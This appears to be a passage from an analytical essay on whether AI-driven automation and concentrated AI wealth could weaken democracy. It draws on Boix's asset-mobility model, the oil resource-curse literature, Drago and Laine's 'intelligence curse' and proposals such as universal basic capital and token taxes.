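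Hungary may be a second exception. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, classed it as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections but falls short of the standards for democracy. Its income is $49,800 per head after adjusting for local prices (OECD, 2026), though it was poorer when its democracy failed. In April 2026, opposition leader Péter Magyar won an election against Viktor Orbán, who had governed since 2010. Magyar must now undo the damage to Hungary's democracy, which Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, considers harder than winning. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, sees the new government making energetic progress despite some stumbles.

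So Hungary counts against the income threshold but supports Boix's faith in elections. He argues that when a new technology hurts voters, politicians who want to keep their jobs respond, perhaps with retraining or limits on the technology. He calls this re-equilibration. In Hungary the correction took sixteen years. Boix also thinks AI could obstruct it. Twentieth-century employers supported spending on schools and health because they needed capable workers, and AI companies with few employees may not. The "intelligence curse" argument takes this worry much further. Voters without good jobs may then demand plain redistribution, which the companies' owners have more reason to resist.

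The United States is the most important test. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) used historical data to estimate that a country with its income and democratic history has an extremely low risk of breakdown. Since then, the country has undergone the kind of erosion that Rau and Stokes associate with inequality. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, mainly because power has become concentrated in the presidency, but they still class it as an electoral democracy and found its elections largely unaffected in 2025. This erosion doesn't contradict Treisman's estimate, which concerned outright breakdown. But the estimate depends on past patterns continuing, and the automation scenarios are about what happens if they don't.

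### Money, poorer countries and surveillance

Owners who can neither leave nor repress can still allow elections and pay to influence the outcome, an option the model omits. Boix reports that the richest 0.01% of American households gave 10 to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012, four times as much as trade unions gave that year. He fears that AI will give its owners more money to spend on politics and on laws that keep out competitors. In the model's terms, such spending lowers the tax that democracy brings, so the rich have less reason to abolish elections, but the poor also get less from them.

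Boix is gloomier about poorer countries because AI may take away their main route to growth. Multinational companies moved factories there for cheap labour, but a factory without workers doesn't need it and could just as well be built near customers in rich countries. Middle-income economies could stagnate or even shrink, while the poorest countries might never industrialise. These countries would face rising inequality without the money or capable state needed to respond, and the dictatorships among them would have no elections to force a response.

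AI may also make repression cheaper. Boix says China's government monitors social media for grievances and had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, many of which could convert passers-by's features into data. Better information lets a dictator arrest a few organisers rather than shoot into a crowd, which costs less and provokes less anger. The opposition can use digital tools too, but Boix found little evidence that they had helped movements bring down dictatorships. He suspects that protesters will turn from the streets to cyberattacks.

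In the model, a low cost of repression can cancel the benefit of mobility. With the original holdings of 0.5 and 3 and σ at 0.1, democracy costs each rich person 0.205. If AI surveillance cuts the cost of repression, ρ, from 0.6 to 0.1, the rich repress even though their wealth is mobile. They would accept democracy only if σ fell below about 0.05. Boix expects strong constitutions and civil societies to prevent such abuse in established democracies, so he thinks AI surveillance would mostly help existing dictatorships last longer.

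China's example also suggests that owners of mobile assets may not want democracy. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) describes how Xi Jinping's government has put AI under a commission led by a close ally, promoted companies that share its priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. People who owe their fortunes to a ruler have little reason to demand elections, even if they could easily move their money.

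### Boix's remedies

Several of Boix's proposals aim to limit inequality and political capture. He wants more education for work that AI complements, strong antitrust enforcement, public campaign money that each citizen can direct to a candidate, and restrictions on corporate donations. Independent agencies would supervise how states and companies use personal data. If AI widens the gap between rich and poor countries, he would gradually open borders to migrants from the global South, since migration might be the only redistribution available to them.

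Boix is wary of a universal basic income, which he thinks could discourage work and schooling, allow employers to pay less and anger voters with steady jobs. He prefers universal basic capital, under which each person would receive a fixed sum at birth and, as an adult, could spend the returns but not the sum itself. A tax on robots could pay for it.

This proposal addresses the cause of the problem in the model, because it raises what the poor own and so reduces their demand for taxes. But Boix would wait until AI has created a permanently unemployed class. By then each owner in the example has 4.6 instead of 3, so any given tax rate costs them more, and a robot tax is subject to the same exit ceiling as any other tax on capital. It would be easier to spread ownership before automation than to persuade the owners to share it afterwards.

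## Would income from AI weaken democracy as oil income is said to do?

People who compare AI with oil usually have one of three arguments in mind. Boix argues that the owners of oil block democracy because oil can't leave the country and voters would tax it heavily. The rentier-state argument is that a government can live on oil money without taxing its citizens, and so has no need to bargain with them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect states and companies to stop investing in people once AI can do their jobs, because nobody powerful will need them any more.

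Only Boix's argument requires an immobile asset. A rentier state can live on foreign aid, which isn't tied to a place, though the state must still be able to obtain the money. The intelligence curse would work the same way wherever the AI ran. If AI wealth turned out to be very mobile, its owners would have less to fear from democracy and few governments could live on taxing it, but AI could replace workers just as easily.

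### What happened in oil states

Between 1950 and 1990, according to Boix's working paper, a country with no oil exports and an income above $8,000 per head had at least a 0.8 probability of being a democracy. For equally rich countries that earned half or more of their export revenue from oil, the probability was 0.3. Boix concluded that the owners of oil use dictatorship to avoid expropriation. But the rentier-state argument predicts the same gap, so we can't use these figures to decide which explanation is right.

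The idea of the rentier state comes from a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that Mahdavy defined such a state by the payments that foreigners make directly to its government. With that money, the government can grow, buy off pressure groups and suppress dissidents without asking its people for anything. Later writers reversed the American revolutionaries' slogan to describe this as "no representation without taxation".

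Michael Ross tested the idea outside the Middle East in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. But Ross measured oil exports as a share of the economy, not of government revenue, so his main result doesn't show that low taxes were the reason. He also suggested that oil raises incomes without bringing the social changes that usually come with growth. His later work, including *The Oil Curse* (2012), made the narrower claim that oil helps existing dictatorships survive, and has done so mainly since the 1970s.

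In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed even the basic correlation between reliance on resources and authoritarianism. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic in the long run as they came to rely more on resources. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this long-run result obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments nationalised their oil industries and prices soared, and from that point the harmful effect on democracy appears in Haber and Menaldo's own data.

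If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect on democracy depends on who collects the income. AI today looks more like oil before the 1970s, since private companies collect most of the income. Private ownership may not fully protect democracy, however. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe studied American states from the late 1920s onwards, where oil and coal were also privately owned. States with more income from oil and coal had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, although they remained democracies.

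Smith and Waldner think the political resource curse is mostly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, and Mexico and Indonesia ended long dictatorships. The small Gulf principalities also weigh heavily in the data because they survived as separate states. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse, and in recent decades oil may have helped some new democracies last. The resource curse is therefore a disputed basis for forecasts about AI.

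### When oil money helps

The political scientist Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil money can push a country toward either autocracy or democracy. It makes power more valuable, so a ruling elite has more reason to keep it. But it also pays for things that voters would otherwise tax the rich to get, so the rich have less reason to fear democracy.

The unequal, immobile economy from the two-class model can illustrate both effects. In that economy, a tax of 0.5 paid for transfers of 0.375 per head. Democracy cost each rich person 1.125, while repression cost 0.6, so the rich repressed. Suppose voters still want only 0.375 per head, and oil provides 0.3 per head. A tax of about 0.08 covers the rest. If a dictatorship would also share the oil money equally, democracy costs each rich person about 0.16, well below the cost of repression, so the rich accept it. But if the rich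 would keep all the oil money under a dictatorship, each of them would get 1.5 from it instead of 0.3. Democracy then costs each of them about 1.36, and they repress.

Dunning expected oil to help democracy most where the rest of the economy is very unequal, because the rich there have the most to fear from taxes, and least where oil is nearly the whole economy. Venezuela is the best-known example. Terry Lynn Karl argued that oil was the most important reason military rule there gave way to a stable democracy. AI fits this account less well, since its owners are among the rich. Taxing AI might spare landowners and retailers, but the AI companies' owners would still have a reason to resist.

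### Did Norway's institutions save it?

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, a working legal system and an attentive press. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. As Boix would expect, voters tax the immobile asset heavily, at 78% of oil companies' profits. But when the oil was found, Norway had no oil elite that could have blocked democracy to avoid such taxes.

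Norway's case alone can't establish that its older institutions protected its democracy, because the country was also fairly equal and had other industries. Drago and Laine cite broader evidence from Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Venezuela complicates this pattern because it had oil for decades before it had a lasting democracy, and that democracy survived for about forty years before it failed.

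By this rule, the timing is good for the United States, because its democracy is far older than its AI companies, although that democracy has recently weakened. But Norway is not a test of the intelligence curse, because its voters kept control of the oil windfall while the country still needed their work. About 70% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults have jobs.

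### Who would run a nationalised AI industry?

A majority could also seize an immobile asset and share it out. Boix thought this could lead to a stable democracy if the asset was land that small farmers could work as productively as large ones. But an oil field produces much more cheaply as one big operation, so a revolutionary government would keep it whole and appoint managers to run it. Over time, those managers would effectively become its owners, and the old conflict would return with a new ruling class. Boix thought this explained the cycles of revolution and dictatorship in much of sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East. As a drastic solution, he proposed helping people emigrate and putting the oil and mines under an international board that democracies would control.

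The working paper doesn't discuss AI, so applying this argument to AI is an inference. But frontier AI also has large economies of scale, and nobody could divide a leading company into millions of equal workshops without losing much of its value. Nationalising the company could give its new managers the power that its shareholders have now. Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion without using Boix. They oppose putting advanced AI under a single national project because the people in charge would control both the technology and most of the economy. Norway's example suggests that a country can keep an asset whole and divide the income, as long as the managers answer to an elected parliament.

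### The intelligence curse, premise by premise

Drago and Laine never cite Boix. They build on research into the resource curse, including work by Acemoglu and Robinson, so the connection to asset mobility is an analogy that others have drawn. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will replace most human labour.
2. States and companies invest in people mainly because people produce things of value.
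3. Without that incentive, they will invest less, and ordinary people will lose their political voice.
4. Voters will be unable to stop this.

The fourth premise is stronger than their view. They expect weak democracies to crumble, but think a stable and effective one can override the incentives.

Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to automate more senior jobs, until some firms have no human employees. Early evidence is consistent with the first step. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment had fallen among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI but held steady for more experienced workers.

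But workers can receive a smaller share of income and still earn more. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that reduced it would raise wages. If labour's share fell from 60% to 40%, for example, wages would rise as long as output per worker grew by more than half. If it fell to 6%, output per worker would have to grow more than tenfold, and at zero no amount of growth would be enough. The paper's estimate also assumes competitive markets, whereas Drago and Laine expect a few AI companies to collect rents from everyone else. The paper is a good objection to alarm about partial automation, but it doesn't address the case Drago and Laine describe, in which AI replaces nearly all workers.

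Formal models don't settle how far AI will replace workers. In *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025), AI displaces workers quickly where it substitutes for them easily, and more slowly where each additional unit of AI adds less than the last. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) gives only a range for unemployment because the result depends heavily on how many displaced workers find new tasks.

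**The powerful invest in people because people produce.** They have also done so out of fear. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, attributes the welfare state, including public education and health care, to the threat of socialist revolution after industrialisation. Two oil dictatorships that Drago and Laine discuss also count against this premise. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per head a year from natural resources, and neither needed its citizens' work to get it. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still at 109 per thousand births. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

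Drago and Laine reply that such concessions are unstable, because a ruler can return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones will make revolt hopeless. Carvalho agrees that military power will stop depending on the size of the population. Drago and Laine's reply preserves their conclusion but changes their argument, because people would then lose out not only from losing their jobs but also from no longer being able to threaten revolt.

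**Investment and political voice decline together.** Drago and Laine's starkest example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where almost three quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day despite $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals. Other resource-rich countries have done much better. Frankel (2026) notes in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* that experience in Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the claim that rising oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing.

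A state can also invest in its citizens without giving them much political power. In Kuwait and Qatar, foreigners do most of the private-sector work, and the state could pay its bills without its citizens' labour. Citizens still get free schooling and health care, but they have limited power over their rulers. If AI income works like oil income, one likely result is that people live comfortably but cannot remove the government. Drago and Laine would still count that as a loss, since people would depend on the goodwill of rulers who could withdraw it.

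**Voters cannot stop this.** Retired people are a counterexample. They produce little for the market, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. But they live among a working majority who expect to retire, and no democracy has had to survive with most of its adults out of work.

Drago and Laine also think competition between countries will limit what voters can choose, because a state that taxes its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that doesn't. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they support this with the history of bronze and iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary men, and power spread again. Drago and Laine concede that culture and institutions can resist such pressure for a long time, which gives voters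 a chance to act if they do so early.

### Their remedies

Drago and Laine group their proposals under three verbs: avert, diffuse and democratise. They want to avert catastrophe by building defences against AI-enabled pandemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, so that governments have no excuse to centralise the technology. They want to diffuse AI through tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, models that people can run and adapt themselves, and a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards. Their proposals to democratise include campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws and faster courts. They also suggest a sovereign wealth fund that would hold shares in highly automated companies and pay part of the returns to citizens.

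The second group of proposals depends on workers having enough time to build up skills and property. Drago and Laine hoped this period would last years, though they admit that people can't stay competitive with AI forever. In April 2025, they calculated from existing trends that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. They assumed that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, but progress has since sped up. This makes the wealth fund more urgent, because a share in AI companies keeps its value even after its owner's skills have lost their value.

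### Related arguments

Several other writers expect AI to weaken democracy by making workers less necessary, and Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, comes closest to Boix. Democracy was rare before industrialisation, and Garfinkel argues that automation could remove the conditions that made it common. People who can't earn a living from work would demand more radical redistribution, so elites would have more to fear from elections, and they would also have less reason to make concessions to people whose labour is worth little. Garfinkel thinks it more likely than not that dictatorship will become the normal form of government again. This argument is the most direct challenge to those who count on voters, because if people won the vote when their work was valuable, they might lose it once their work is worthless.

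Stephanie Bell and Anton Korinek make a less sweeping case in *AI's Economic Peril* (2023). They worry that AI will shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who can use their money to gain political influence and widen the gap further. This can happen without mass unemployment and while elections continue.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues go further than Drago and Laine. Governments and markets respond to people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to gradually stop serving human interests, even if nobody plans it. Drago and Laine describe a human elite gaining power, at least at first, but Kulveit and colleagues think that elite may eventually lose control too.

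In a LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one commenter objected that an AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerously capable, so losing jobs would be the smaller problem. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a basic division between experts who expect AI to replace workers within a recognisable economy and those who expect people to lose control of AI. The oil analogy is useful only in the first case, where somebody still owns the AI and a government can still tax it.

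### Could a tax on AI create a rentier state?

Governments will need new revenue if income shifts from workers to capital. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, illustrate this with a formula from Korinek and Lee Lockwood. If α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink when tax rates rise, the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP, is

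(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is set at 1 for illustration, this maximum is 37.5% of GDP when capital earns 40% of income and about 9% when capital earns 90%.

Their alternative is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies bill for. A 10% tax would raise 10 cents on a $1 purchase. Only final consumers would pay the tax, and the cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. The revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, so governments with no AI companies of their own could collect it.

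Irwin and colleagues discuss several objections to the tax. It might slow innovation, people could avoid it by running models on their own machines, and the countries with the leading AI companies might block it. Canada's retreat on its digital tax suggests that the last objection is serious.

They also share Drago and Laine's worry that a state funded by AI taxes would lose its reason to serve its citizens, and want governments to pass the tax before that happens. But passing it early wouldn't remove the incentive, since a later government could keep the tax and cut what it pays for. Who pays the tax matters more than when it is passed. A token tax on residents raises money only if they can afford to buy AI services, so a government that let them become poor would lose revenue. Revenue from a tax on what AI companies earn abroad doesn't depend on residents' incomes and is much closer to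 Mahdavy's definition of a rent. The United States and China, which have most of the leading companies, are therefore the most likely to become AI rentier states.

AI income would still differ from oil income in that heavy taxes discourage new investment in AI, an effect that *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* includes in its model. An AI rentier state would have to keep investors willing to build, which could make it more attentive to AI companies than to its citizens. Even a token tax would stop tying the government to the public if most households lived on government payments, because it would only take back part of what the government had given them. For the tie to last, people would need income of their own, from work or from a share in the AI.
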